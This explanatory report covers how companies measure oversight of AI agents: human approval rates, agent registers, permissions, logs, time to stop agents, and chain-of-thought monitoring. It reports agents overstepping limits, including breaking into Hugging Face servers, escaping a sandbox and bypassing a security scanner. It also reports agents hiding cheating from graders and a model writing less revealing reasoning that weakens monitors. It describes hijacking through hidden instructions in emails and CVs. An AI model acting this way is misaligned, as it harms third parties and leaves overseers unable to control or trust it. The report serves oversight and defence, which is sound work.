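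The experiment also shows that a change in the approval rate can be misleading. If people behaved the same way with 995 harmless requests and 5 harmful ones, moving from the simplest screen to the best one would cut approvals from about 915 to 855. People would refuse about 60 more requests, but only 1 or 2 of those would be harmful.

An agent that games a check may do nothing that an approver would refuse. The customer-service agent's holding replies are each polite and within its permissions, so someone who approves them one at a time may never notice that no complaint gets resolved. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study show how easily people accept work that has passed its tests, although those defects were not deliberate cheating.

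Approval is weakest against concealed sabotage. An agent can leave test cases out of a comparison without requesting approval. When it does request approval, it may also write the explanation that the approver reads. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from its classifier's input so that they can't influence the classifier to make a bad decision. Human approvers usually don't have this protection.

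### Fewer, better-chosen approvals

If reviewers pay less attention with each approval request, a company could limit requests to the actions that matter most, for example by asking only about those that can't be undone. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls (single actions by an agent) from its public service, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

Suppose that 8 of the 1,000 requests in the earlier example are irreversible, and that 3 of the 5 harmful requests are among them. A reviewer who sees all 1,000 and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones stops 0.7 on average. A reviewer who sees only the 8 irreversible requests would stop as many by catching 23% of the 3 harmful ones, and would have far more time to examine each request. The other 2 harmful actions would go ahead without approval, so the company must be able to detect and reverse them.

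In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The high rejection rate for Claude's plans, 39%, suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with a stream of commands. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so this rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

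Asking for approval less often is not enough by itself. Another group in Yan's experiment first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action. They received an average of 10.9 requests, compared with 18 for people who decided on every action, but 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead, compared with 40%. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach they were asked about. The session was probably too short for fatigue to matter much, and some of this group joined later without random assignment. Still, the result is a reason to improve the information in each request as well as reduce the number of requests.

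Anthropic recommends auto mode for most users but advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A company that follows this approach should expect its approval rate to fall. If the reviewer in the example caught 80% of the harmful requests among the 8, the approval rate would be 70%, down from 99.9% when the same person was clicking through all 1,000.

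## Agent inventories, permissions, logs and stopping times

A person who approves an agent's actions can refuse only the requests that reach them. A company can also limit what its agents can do, record what they did and prepare to stop them quickly. It can measure all of these safeguards.

### How companies calculate the figures

Four of the measures are shares of the agents in operation. A company counts how many of these agents:

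- are on its register;
- have their own identity, meaning a login or key that no person or other agent uses;
- have least-privilege access, meaning only the access their task needs;
- have complete logs of their actions.

The remaining measure is a time, which runs from an agent's first unwanted action to the moment it can no longer act.

These shares are hard to measure because the company needs to know how many agents it has in total. If it counts only the agents on its register, the registered share will always be 100%. Suppose a register lists 180 agents, and a separate search of cloud accounts, network traffic and laptops finds 150 running agents, of which 120 are on the register. The register then covers about 80% of running agents, or less if the register and the search both missed some. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide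 written jointly by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, recommends regularly reconciling the register with the agents that are running.

Microsoft keeps a registry of its own AI agents. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026), the registry automatically collects each agent's owner, intended users and lifecycle stage, and staff work with the product teams to resolve discrepancies. VentureBeat's *Microsoft says ungoverned AI agents could become corporate double agents* puts the total at more than 500,000 agents, up from Microsoft's earlier count of more than 100,000. Part of the increase may be old agents that the company had only just found.

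A registry can automatically list agents only from systems it is connected to. Microsoft warns that agents installed on laptops can read files and run code without using a cloud service that the company manages. Agents can also create temporary sub-agents, so one company might count an agent and its 50 sub-agents as one entry, while another might count them as 51.

A company may be unable to tell an agent's actions from a person's if the two don't have separate identities. In a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks, 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities, and 40% of organisations, rising to 46% in finance, had been unable to reconstruct what an agent did (Pogorelec, 2026, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*).

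To measure least privilege, a company can compare each agent's permissions with its task or with the permissions it used in the past 90 days. Comparing them with past use is easier to automate but less reliable. It can flag access that an agent needs to prepare the annual accounts but has not used for ten months, and it misses access to payroll records that an agent reads every day without authority.

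A company can check its agents' logs by choosing agents at random, using the logs to reconstruct what each one did over the past 30 days, and comparing the result with records from the systems they worked on. If the customer database has records of 300 changes by an agent and the agent's log lists only 280, the log is incomplete.

### What EMA found

The most detailed figures on these safeguards come from EMA's August 2026 survey of 202 technology and security leaders. Of those surveyed, 65% reported an agent acting out of scope. About 43% of the organisations ran 6 to 20 agents, and nearly 40% ran more than 20. The table combines results from Mascellino, TechInformed and SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026).

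| Safeguard | Organisations that had it | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, central inventory of all agents | 53% | 47% lacked one |
| Unique identity for every agent, required and enforced | 54.5% | 32.2% required it but enforced it inconsistently; 3% let agents share or inherit credentials |
| Only the access the task requires | 32.7% | 38.1% gave broad access and reviewed it periodically; 7.9% rarely or never reviewed it; nearly 11% gave agents all the permissions of whoever deployed them; almost 9% had no consistent process |
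| Authorisation check when the agent attempts an action | 34.2% | 38% relied on periodic policy reviews; 21% on standing permissions |
| Complete record of an agent's past 30 days, easily produced | About 54% | 46.1% could not easily produce one |
| Automatic detection and containment within minutes | 32.2% | 54.5% needed hours and manual steps; 8% would notice only at a scheduled review; 4% only after measurable harm |

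These figures are shares of organisations, not of agents, so a company with 500 agents counts the same as one with six. Cequence Security paid for the survey, and its security chief, Randolph Barr, presented one figure as a share of agents when he spoke of "33% of agents" having least privilege.

The wording may also exaggerate some gaps. A company that lists its eight agents accurately in a spreadsheet lacks an automated inventory but still knows which agents it has. The 46% who couldn't easily produce a full record may include companies that could assemble one in a week, though that would be too slow if an agent were deleting files.

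Cequence also has an interest in the result. Its blog post on the findings, *Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026), ends by recommending the company's product for controlling agents. The sample leans towards North America, where 71% of respondents' organisations had their headquarters.

### Confident of least privilege

Of EMA's respondents, 94% were very confident (48.5%) or somewhat confident (45.5%) that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave new agents least-privilege access.

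Even if everyone who provided least privilege was confident, at least 61% of the sample, or about two thirds of the confident group, was confident without providing it. The conflict remains when counting only the "very confident", because at least 16% of the sample was very confident without providing it.

At least 23% of the sample was confident despite rare reviews, inherited permissions or no consistent process. This minimum assumes that all 38.1% who gave agents broad access and reviewed it periodically removed all the excess access at those reviews. The sponsor's interest can't easily explain the gap between confidence and practice, because the same people answered both questions.

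Barr says that confidence usually comes from having followed a procedure. An employee fills in a form, agrees to a list of rules and receives approval for an agent, and everyone assumes that the agent's access is correct. A company that asks managers to certify their own agents might therefore report 94% to its directors, when comparing the agents' permissions with their tasks would give a much lower figure.

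Surveys also find misplaced confidence about inventories. In Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 68% of 418 professionals reported high confidence that they could see their agents, and 82% had discovered previously unknown ones in the past year, so at least half gave both answers. The Alliance treats this as a contradiction, but a company that searches carefully will find more unknown agents than one that never looks. Repeated discoveries, reported by 41% of respondents, are more worrying because agents evidently kept appearing outside the register. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

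### An abandoned agent

Suppose a furniture retailer's purchasing team builds an agent in January to read suppliers' emails and update delivery dates. The agent gets its own mailbox and a key to the supplier database. The key also lets it change bank details, which the task doesn't require.

The agent confuses order numbers, so in April the team gives up and asks suppliers to write to staff again. Nobody cancels the key, and the agent still starts up whenever an email arrives. In June, the employee who built it leaves the company.

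In September, a fraudster sends the old mailbox a message with a hidden instruction to replace a supplier's bank details. The agent replaces them, and the retailer sends its next payment to the fraudster. In October, the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

| Measure | What it would show from June to August |
|---|---|
| On the register | An entry with no owner and no activity since April |
| Own identity | A pass |
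| Least privilege | A pass if the company checks only that someone approved the access; a failure if it compares access with current need |
| Complete logs | A pass, with almost nothing to read |
| Time to detect and stop | No figure, because nothing has happened yet |

The register would be the best warning, provided somebody acts on entries without an owner. Microsoft's registry flags agents without an owner, including those whose creators have left the company, along with unused and duplicate agents. If the team had never registered the agent, a search for working keys that match no entry would find it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends refusing access to any agent or key missing from the register, which would have made an unregistered agent useless from the start.

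If the agent had used its creator's login instead of its own identity, it might have stopped working when the company closed that account in June. Separate identities make agents easier to trace and switch off, but they also let agents keep running after their creators' accounts are closed. A company that uses them should therefore cancel an agent's keys when its work ends. Only 21% of respondents in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

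It is hard to say how many abandoned agents still have access. According to TechInformed, EMA asked survey respondents what happened to most of their company's agent pilots that failed to reach production; 19% said the company had paused them indefinitely and 12% that it had discontinued or abandoned them. Cequence reports the combined 31% as a share of pilots, though it is a share of respondents, and says many of those pilots had credentials that nobody cleaned up. The 31% doesn't measure how many credentials still work.

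Retiring an agent should cover more than its key. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* also lists the agent's data, memory, tools and logs. The retailer should keep the logs somewhere safe, because without them its investigators could not connect the October complaint to the September email.

### Time to detect and time to stop

Trellix, another security company, surveyed 600 chief information security officers (CISOs) at companies with more than 1,000 employees. An insider is anyone who acts with legitimate access, and 78% of the CISOs also counted any AI agent with such access. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the CISOs said it took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond.

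If a company takes an average of 15 hours to stop an agent, an agent that takes one action a minute can take 900 actions in that time. The runs in Anthropic's four intrusions lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so some of them would have finished before the company stopped them.

But the 15 hours doesn't measure how quickly companies stop agents. On average, AI or other autonomous systems accounted for 28% of insider incidents at the affected companies, and people caused the rest. An agent can work faster than a person, which leaves less time to stop it, but a company can also switch it off without involving human resources. Respondents estimated the times themselves, and Trellix (2025) advertises "AI-powered cybersecurity", so the company benefits if human teams look slow.

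The 15-hour figure may be far too low. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) puts the average time to contain an insider incident at 67 days, more than 100 times as long. The Ponemon Institute did the research, which covered negligent, malicious and deceived employees. It interviewed staff at 354 organisations, all of which had suffered a material insider event. Serious cases probably take longer, and "contain" may include more of the clean-up than "respond" does. DTEX sells software for managing insider risk.

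EMA asked specifically about agents, but its question was about what companies could do, which they may never have tried. Most respondents to ISACA's poll didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system. A company would get a better figure from a drill in which a harmless test agent opens a forbidden file at an unannounced time and the company records when someone notices and when the agent loses its access. Stopping the program isn't enough if its key still works or its sub-agents keep running. Pogorelec adds that cancelling a shared key can disrupt other services, which gives staff a reason to hesitate.

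The average detection time for real incidents leaves out the ones nobody has found. Suppose a company detects nine incidents after an hour each and misses one more. Its average is one hour. If it discovers the missed incident six months after the event, the average rises to about 440 hours, even though its monitoring hasn't become slower. The median and the longest time would be more informative.

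### What an agent could do

Inventory, identity and permission figures describe what an agent could do and who would be responsible for it. Logs determine whether the company could reconstruct the agent's actions. A company can score 100% on all four shares while its agents misbehave. The safeguards still limit the damage, but how much depends on which of the four behaviours occurs.

Permissions help most against hijacking. If a recruitment agent can't send email outside the company, an instruction hidden in a CV can't make it send salary bands to a stranger. Permissions are less useful if the agent needs to send outside email. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an attacker who alters contracts and approves payments through a purchasing agent that has too much access. The agent acts under its own trusted identity, so the resulting logs "appear legitimate".

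Least privilege also limits overreach, but an official list of permissions can understate what an agent can reach. The finance agent had permission only to read the ledger, so it would pass a least-privilege check. It could still change the ledger, because a file it could read contained an administrator's password, and the log would attribute its corrections to the administrator. When a company assesses an agent's access, it has to include every password and key the agent can reach.

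Permissions are a weak defence against gaming a check, because the agent often needs the same access to do the work properly. The customer-service agent must be able to send replies and close complaints. In a similar example from Dasher, an agent that is allowed to make refunds issues hundreds of them. Identity checks confirm that the agent has permission, but not that the refunds make sense. A company can at least prevent a coding agent from editing the tests used to grade it.

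A log that the agent can't alter is the most useful safeguard against concealed sabotage. If the agent that compared two systems reports that it ran every test, a separate record can show that it left some out. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs, requiring a person to approve any request to delete them, and comparing agents' reports with system records. Its guide describes an update agent that deletes firewall logs because a malicious employee asks it to "clean up" while installing a patch. If an agent harms the work only through poor judgement, even a complete log may contain nothing suspicious.

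### The ceiling on other indicators

Gaps in a company's agent inventory and logs also limit what its other indicators can detect. An automated monitor can't read unlogged actions, an approval rate leaves out agents that never request approval, and a reviewer can't sample the work of an unlisted agent.

Suppose a company runs 200 agents, has 160 on its register, and keeps complete logs for 120 of those. If all 200 are equally active and equally likely to misbehave, the company records 60% of bad events, so even a perfect monitor and perfect reviewers can't find more than that in the logs. If the monitor flags half of the recorded bad events and reviewers correctly classify 80% of those it flags, the chance of detecting a bad event is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24.

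The share of agents with complete logs can also differ from the share of activity the logs cover. If each of the 80 agents without complete logs does three times as much as each of the others, the logs cover only a third of the activity, and the chance of detection falls to about 0.13. The unlogged agents may also be riskier than average, since they include agents that employees installed privately or forgot to switch off. Logging all 200 would raise the chance of detection to 0.40 without improving the monitor.

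## Automated monitoring of what agents do

Agents' logs contain far more text than a company's staff can read, so some AI developers use a monitor, usually another AI model, to read their agents' trajectories and flag suspect ones. The number of flags is the only commonly used indicator that companies designed specifically to find misaligned behaviour.

### From trajectory to alert

In March 2026, OpenAI described the monitor it runs on its internal coding agents. At that time, the monitor was OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reads the whole conversation: the user's messages, the agent's replies, its tool calls and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts). According to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, it flags actions that depart from what the user intended or break company policy.

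A monitor with this much access could catch the finance agent that corrected the ledger without permission. The user's message would show that the task was to reconcile invoices, and the tool calls would show the agent logging in as an administrator. The chain of thought might also reveal whether the agent knew it had no authority to do so.

The monitor grades suspicious conversations by severity. OpenAI reserves the highest level for rare and serious cases, such as coherent scheming. Within 30 minutes, the more serious cases reach human reviewers from the staff responsible for safety oversight and security incidents.

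Grading takes judgement. In one conversation, an agent was asked for the time hundreds of times, probably by an automated script. The agent began replying with its own instructions, including one to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI considered this extreme confusion rather than a serious attempt at hijacking, but some outside readers thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop.

Some of those readers also worried about using one OpenAI model to monitor another. If a model had a hidden goal, a monitor built from the same model might share that goal and not flag the agent's behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges this concern and runs several monitors, including older models, on every trajectory. It still relies mainly on its strongest models, partly because the misbehaviour it usually finds comes from an excessive focus on finishing the task, which wouldn't lead a monitor to hide what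 the agent did.

### Five months of figures

OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of trajectories in five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from staff tests, and no highest-level alerts for real conversations. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was unmonitored, mostly from custom or local setups.

Suppose the total was 20 million trajectories. A thousand alerts would then be one for every 20,000. But AiNews reports only that each of the most common flagged behaviours made up less than 1% of traffic, so each could account for almost 200,000 trajectories. Minor flags could therefore far outnumber moderate alerts, and OpenAI could change the published figure by moving the line between the two levels.

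It is also unclear how many of the 1,000 alerts were real and how many came from deliberate tests. Readers could have calculated the monitor's detection rate from those tests if OpenAI had published how many test attacks its staff made and how many the monitor missed.

OpenAI could not yet measure how often its monitor misses real misbehaviour. The best evidence it offered, according to IT Brief UK, was that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported independently, and others that nobody reported. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so a monitor could flag everything they report and still miss most subtle cases.

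The uncovered 0.1% would be up to 20,000 trajectories out of 20 million, or 20 for every moderate alert. Custom setups may also be riskier than ordinary ones, because engineers often build them for unusual work. The 0.1% referred only to coding, so the calculation left out an even larger gap in coverage.

### The Hugging Face incident

In May 2026, some agents in OpenAI's training runs couldn't complete their tasks because they couldn't access the files they needed. One of them left a note in a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know about the message board.

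Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a second warning, on 27 June, when a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to agents using the message board during a cybersecurity evaluation, but decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and caused an outage. OpenAI found that an intruder had administrator-level access, removed it, repaired the service and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

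The agents regained internet access the next day. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after another security alert.

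The evaluation, ExploitGym, gave the agents a strong incentive to cheat. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents spent days trying to make their answers look legitimate but gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how they had found the answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the chain-of-thought monitors covered many large training runs and "a significant majority" of internal coding, but did not run on these evaluations. Ordinary security tools alerted staff to unusual network traffic and account activity, but did not show what the agents were trying to do. The agents' reasoning often made this clear. For example, one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued anyway.

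OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible given how openly the agents reasoned, but OpenAI had by then studied the incident and made its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so a new kind of incident would be a harder test. An alert also has to lead to action, which did not happen on 27 June. OpenAI has since required staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

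### How one high figure can hide a gap

Both statements about OpenAI's coverage can be true. The monitor could cover 99.9% of coding conversations and none of the evaluations, because the total did not include the evaluations.

| Kind of work | Agent sessions | Share monitored | Serious events | Serious events the monitor could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9,000,000 | 99.9% | 20 | 20 |
| Testing and research | 1,000,000 | 0% | 80 | 0 |
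| All work | 10,000,000 | 89.9% | 100 | 20 |

This company could report coverage of 99.9% or 89.9%, depending on whether it included testing and research. Directors could not tell from either figure that 80% of the serious events occurred in work the monitor did not cover. They would learn more from a list of every kind of work agents do, with a coverage figure for each, including zero for unmonitored work.

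Testing and research can easily be the riskiest category. Companies often test models newer than the ones they use for coding, and switch off safeguards to find out what the models can do. The Hugging Face agents ran without the safety instructions and automatic checks that OpenAI's customers get. When OpenAI later added its usual product software and instructions, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

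*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) estimates that about 75% to 94% of the agent traffic through one internal interface from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring in July. The figure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was 99.2%. According to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

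In August, OpenAI also extended its monitoring by requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) reports that the company now monitors all such runs and evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Astra is more capable than Sol, so the paper confirms monitoring for a narrower range of models than the August rule covers.

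### From single actions to whole trajectories

A monitor can also cover the right agent but look at too little of its work at once. OpenAI learned this from the long-running model that it paused after finding failures its evaluations had missed. The model often kept trying when it reached a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's rules called for entries to be posted on the public website GitHub, and the model followed those rules instead. Its sandbox should have prevented this, but after an hour the model found a weakness in it and posted its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting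 entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from retrieving other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model got past the scanner in a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to bypass the scanner. A check of one action at a time can miss such a plan, and so can a person who approves requests one by one.

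During the pause in access, OpenAI built new tests from these failures. It also found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to improve. A new monitor reads the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user. The user then decides whether to continue, so the protection still depends partly on someone who may be in a hurry to get the result.

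Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. With the new safeguards, the system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low-severity. However, the model didn't necessarily misbehave in the same way the second time, and a small set of known failures can't show how the monitor would handle new ones. OpenAI's account gives no detection rate, so readers can't tell whether "considerably more" means 60% or 95%.

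Some of the misses also look more serious than their grade suggests. In one, the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on a shared computing system, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, without a good reason, the model explored its user's other machines and tried to enter other employees' machines. Both incidents would be minor on a scale based on harm, but might be more serious on one based on behaviour.

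OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its other agents to the Hugging Face attack. It reported no serious circumvention of safeguards by the long-running model in the several weeks since access resumed. That statement covered only one model under limited access, but readers could easily have taken it as reassurance about OpenAI's internal use in general.

In *openai shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the decision to take a popular model offline but considered it bad news that such a decision counted as good news. The post's main criticism is that a company that only patches each new failure is "sitting on a time bomb", though finding failures in use can help if it leads the company to the underlying cause. OpenAI's memory training addressed a cause, but it is less clear whether the company also reduced the model's tendency to push past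 restrictions or only taught it to avoid the situations that had already caused trouble.

### How accurate monitors are

Automated monitoring has its most favourable results in detecting reward hacking, where the trajectory often shows an agent taking a shortcut. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacks in agents' logs, although they sometimes missed subtle cases. The models also produced about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so about 40% of their flags were genuine.

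If cheating were ten times rarer in a company's own traffic than in the study, at most one flag in 16 would be genuine.

The same study found that AI models detected 71% to 81% of artificial cases of deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's monitor caught about 2% of cases when the company told Astra to avoid detection, though that test used different models and tasks.

A monitor also needs a complete transcript. In the Hugging Face incident, agents shared discoveries across separate evaluations, so one agent's trajectory contained only part of the attack. One agent hesitated because its instructions didn't cover an attack on Hugging Face. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A monitor reading only the first agent's trajectory would have had to infer that the permission came from another agent with no right to give it.

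Agents may also tamper with the record of their tool use, as some tried to do in this incident to hide their cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders read, and the models described the attempts openly in their reasoning.

The chain of thought can also mislead a monitor, as it did in Anthropic's worst intrusion, but in the Hugging Face case it was some of the clearest evidence of misconduct. A company can run one monitor with access to the chain of thought and one without, and have a person review the trajectories where the two disagree.

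Developers layer their monitors to keep costs down. OpenAI's current system starts with activation probes, which check the numbers a model computes as it works for warning signs. Flagged cases then go through an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation before people respond. The later layers can't catch a bad case that the first one misses, so OpenAI also needs to check unflagged traffic. Its October account lists audits of current internal traffic among its methods.

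### Fewer flags from a less readable model

OpenAI argues that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor, because it has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

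The second finding makes the first harder to interpret. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor flags 80 of those cases. If Astra gets 40 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor still catching 80% of cases, or 100 times with the monitor catching only 40%. To tell which happened, OpenAI needs evidence that doesn't depend on the monitor.

In the hacking test with a hidden second flag, Sol often attacked the surrounding equipment and Astra never did. The test records what a model does, regardless of what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes another test, in which an automatic reviewer refused one of the model's actions during simulated office work. The model could then stop, look for a safer alternative, try a similar command or exploit a weakness in the reviewer's setup. Astra never tried to circumvent the reviewer.

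These results make it likely that Astra overreaches less in situations like the ones tested. Critics accept the numbers but doubt that they hold in other situations. Greenblatt's objection, that OpenAI may have suppressed particular behaviours without removing their cause, applies here too.

OpenAI says it has found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and thinks the risk to monitoring may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Difficult misconduct usually takes planning, and a monitor can read the plan if the model has to write it down. This argument becomes weaker if later models can plan more without writing.

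The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. A company that compares this year's flags with last year's therefore has to repeat its detection tests whenever it changes models.

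Training can make the problem worse. If a developer penalises a model whenever the monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that doesn't get flagged without behaving any better. The flag count would fall, and directors would take this as an improvement. OpenAI's account of its monitoring discusses how to avoid rewarding such concealment.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside alignment training, sandboxes and safeguards that block actions, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines monitoring with fixed tests and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. If Astra is as well aligned as OpenAI believes, the loss of readability matters less. But OpenAI has to judge Astra's alignment partly with tools that depend on that readability, so the loss also makes the alignment harder to verify.

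### Outside assessors inside the developers

Outsiders can't check most of these figures because the monitors, logs and internal models are inside the company. Charnock and colleagues propose "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators would check the figures from inside the company. Regulators already place inspectors on site in industries such as nuclear power, banking and meat production.

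METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This shows that one capable outsider can quickly find problems that a company's own testing missed. The assessment did not produce a detection rate for Anthropic's monitoring, and it did not cover most of the company's internal activity.

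METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the Hugging Face incident. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' conduct. OpenAI had initially planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice. They couldn't question the model that drove the attack or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI had stopped running the model on 25 July, a sensible precaution that probably made the investigation harder.

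Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would examine whether monitors cover the important activity and reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff respond properly to the flags. They would also assess the agents' permissions and the models' alignment. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would say whether any redaction affects the conclusions. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

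The practical objections are that evaluators may see trade secrets unrelated to their work, their findings could expose the developer to lawsuits, and engineers have to spend time helping them. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising their access and agreeing terms in advance. The evaluators' independence is harder to guarantee while the developer decides whom to invite and can end the arrangement. The paper therefore recommends taking serious unresolved problems to the board and, eventually, to a government body.

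monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that assessors test six specific claims. The first is that monitors operate in every context in which the developer uses models internally. Others are that the monitors would detect a "rogue internal deployment" and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. OpenAI's March figures would not have supported the first claim, because they covered only coding. Apollo Research, which developed this approach, has announced a pilot with OpenAI.

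### What ordinary companies can copy

A bank or retailer can get some monitoring from its supplier. OpenAI runs a misalignment monitor on all of Astra's tool use in customers' work, which it says takes significant computing power. If the monitor flags an action in ChatGPT or Codex, it may pause the task and ask the user to review it. If it flags an action when the customer's own software is calling the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI expects some of these interruptions to be false alarms.

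Customers can also use Codex's "auto-review", in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions before the agent takes them. In preliminary tests on records from the Hugging Face incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But a supplier's monitor doesn't automatically include a customer's internal rules. It might detect the theft of a password but miss a forbidden change to bank details by a purchasing agent that is allowed to change delivery dates. The customer has to put such rules in the agent's instructions or check that the agent follows them.

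A company that uses agents from several suppliers also has several monitors, with different definitions and thresholds. It should ask each supplier which activity the monitor covers, what share of planted test cases it catches and whether customers receive a record of every flag. If a supplier only interrupts tasks and provides no record, the company can log the interruptions itself and investigate a sample. Otherwise, an employee could dismiss the same warning every day and no one else would know.

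A company that runs its own monitor has more control but pays more. Suppose its agents run 200,000 sessions a month, each containing 50,000 tokens, and a strong model costs $10 per million tokens. Using that model to read every session would cost $100,000 a month. A cheaper model at $1 per million tokens could read them all for $10,000 and pass 2% to the strong model for another $2,000. The company would save $88,000 a month, but it would miss any bad session that the cheaper model failed to pass on.

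Investigating after a failure can cost far more than monitoring. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to examine 50 petabytes of data, after notifying more than 100 organisations of unauthorised agent activity. Few companies have nearly as much data to search, but any company will spend less investigating its own agents if it keeps good logs in one place.

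Monitoring agents also means monitoring employees, because the conversations contain whatever staff typed, which might include a medical problem or a complaint about a manager. Leaving out the user's messages would protect their privacy, but the monitor then couldn't check whether the user had authorised an action. A reasonable compromise is to monitor only agents that can take consequential actions, limit who can read flagged conversations, delete unflagged ones after a fixed period, and forbid managers to use any of the conversations in performance reviews. Companies should tell staff about the monitoring before it starts, as the law requires in many countries.

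Limited access to the model's reasoning also restricts monitoring. A model provider may give customers only a summary of the chain of thought, or none of it, and customers can't normally inspect the model's internal computations. They can still record tool calls, the instructions the agent received and the changes it made. For a purchasing agent, these records would be enough to reveal an unexpected change to a supplier's bank details, but they would be much less useful for finding out whether an agent deliberately wrote a poor report.

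A company with a small budget could start by monitoring the few agents that can move money, change permissions or send data outside the company. It could test the monitor by replaying its own past incidents, as OpenAI did, and repeat the test whenever it changes models. OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires no advanced technology, but someone with the authority to stop an agent has to be on call whenever agents are running.
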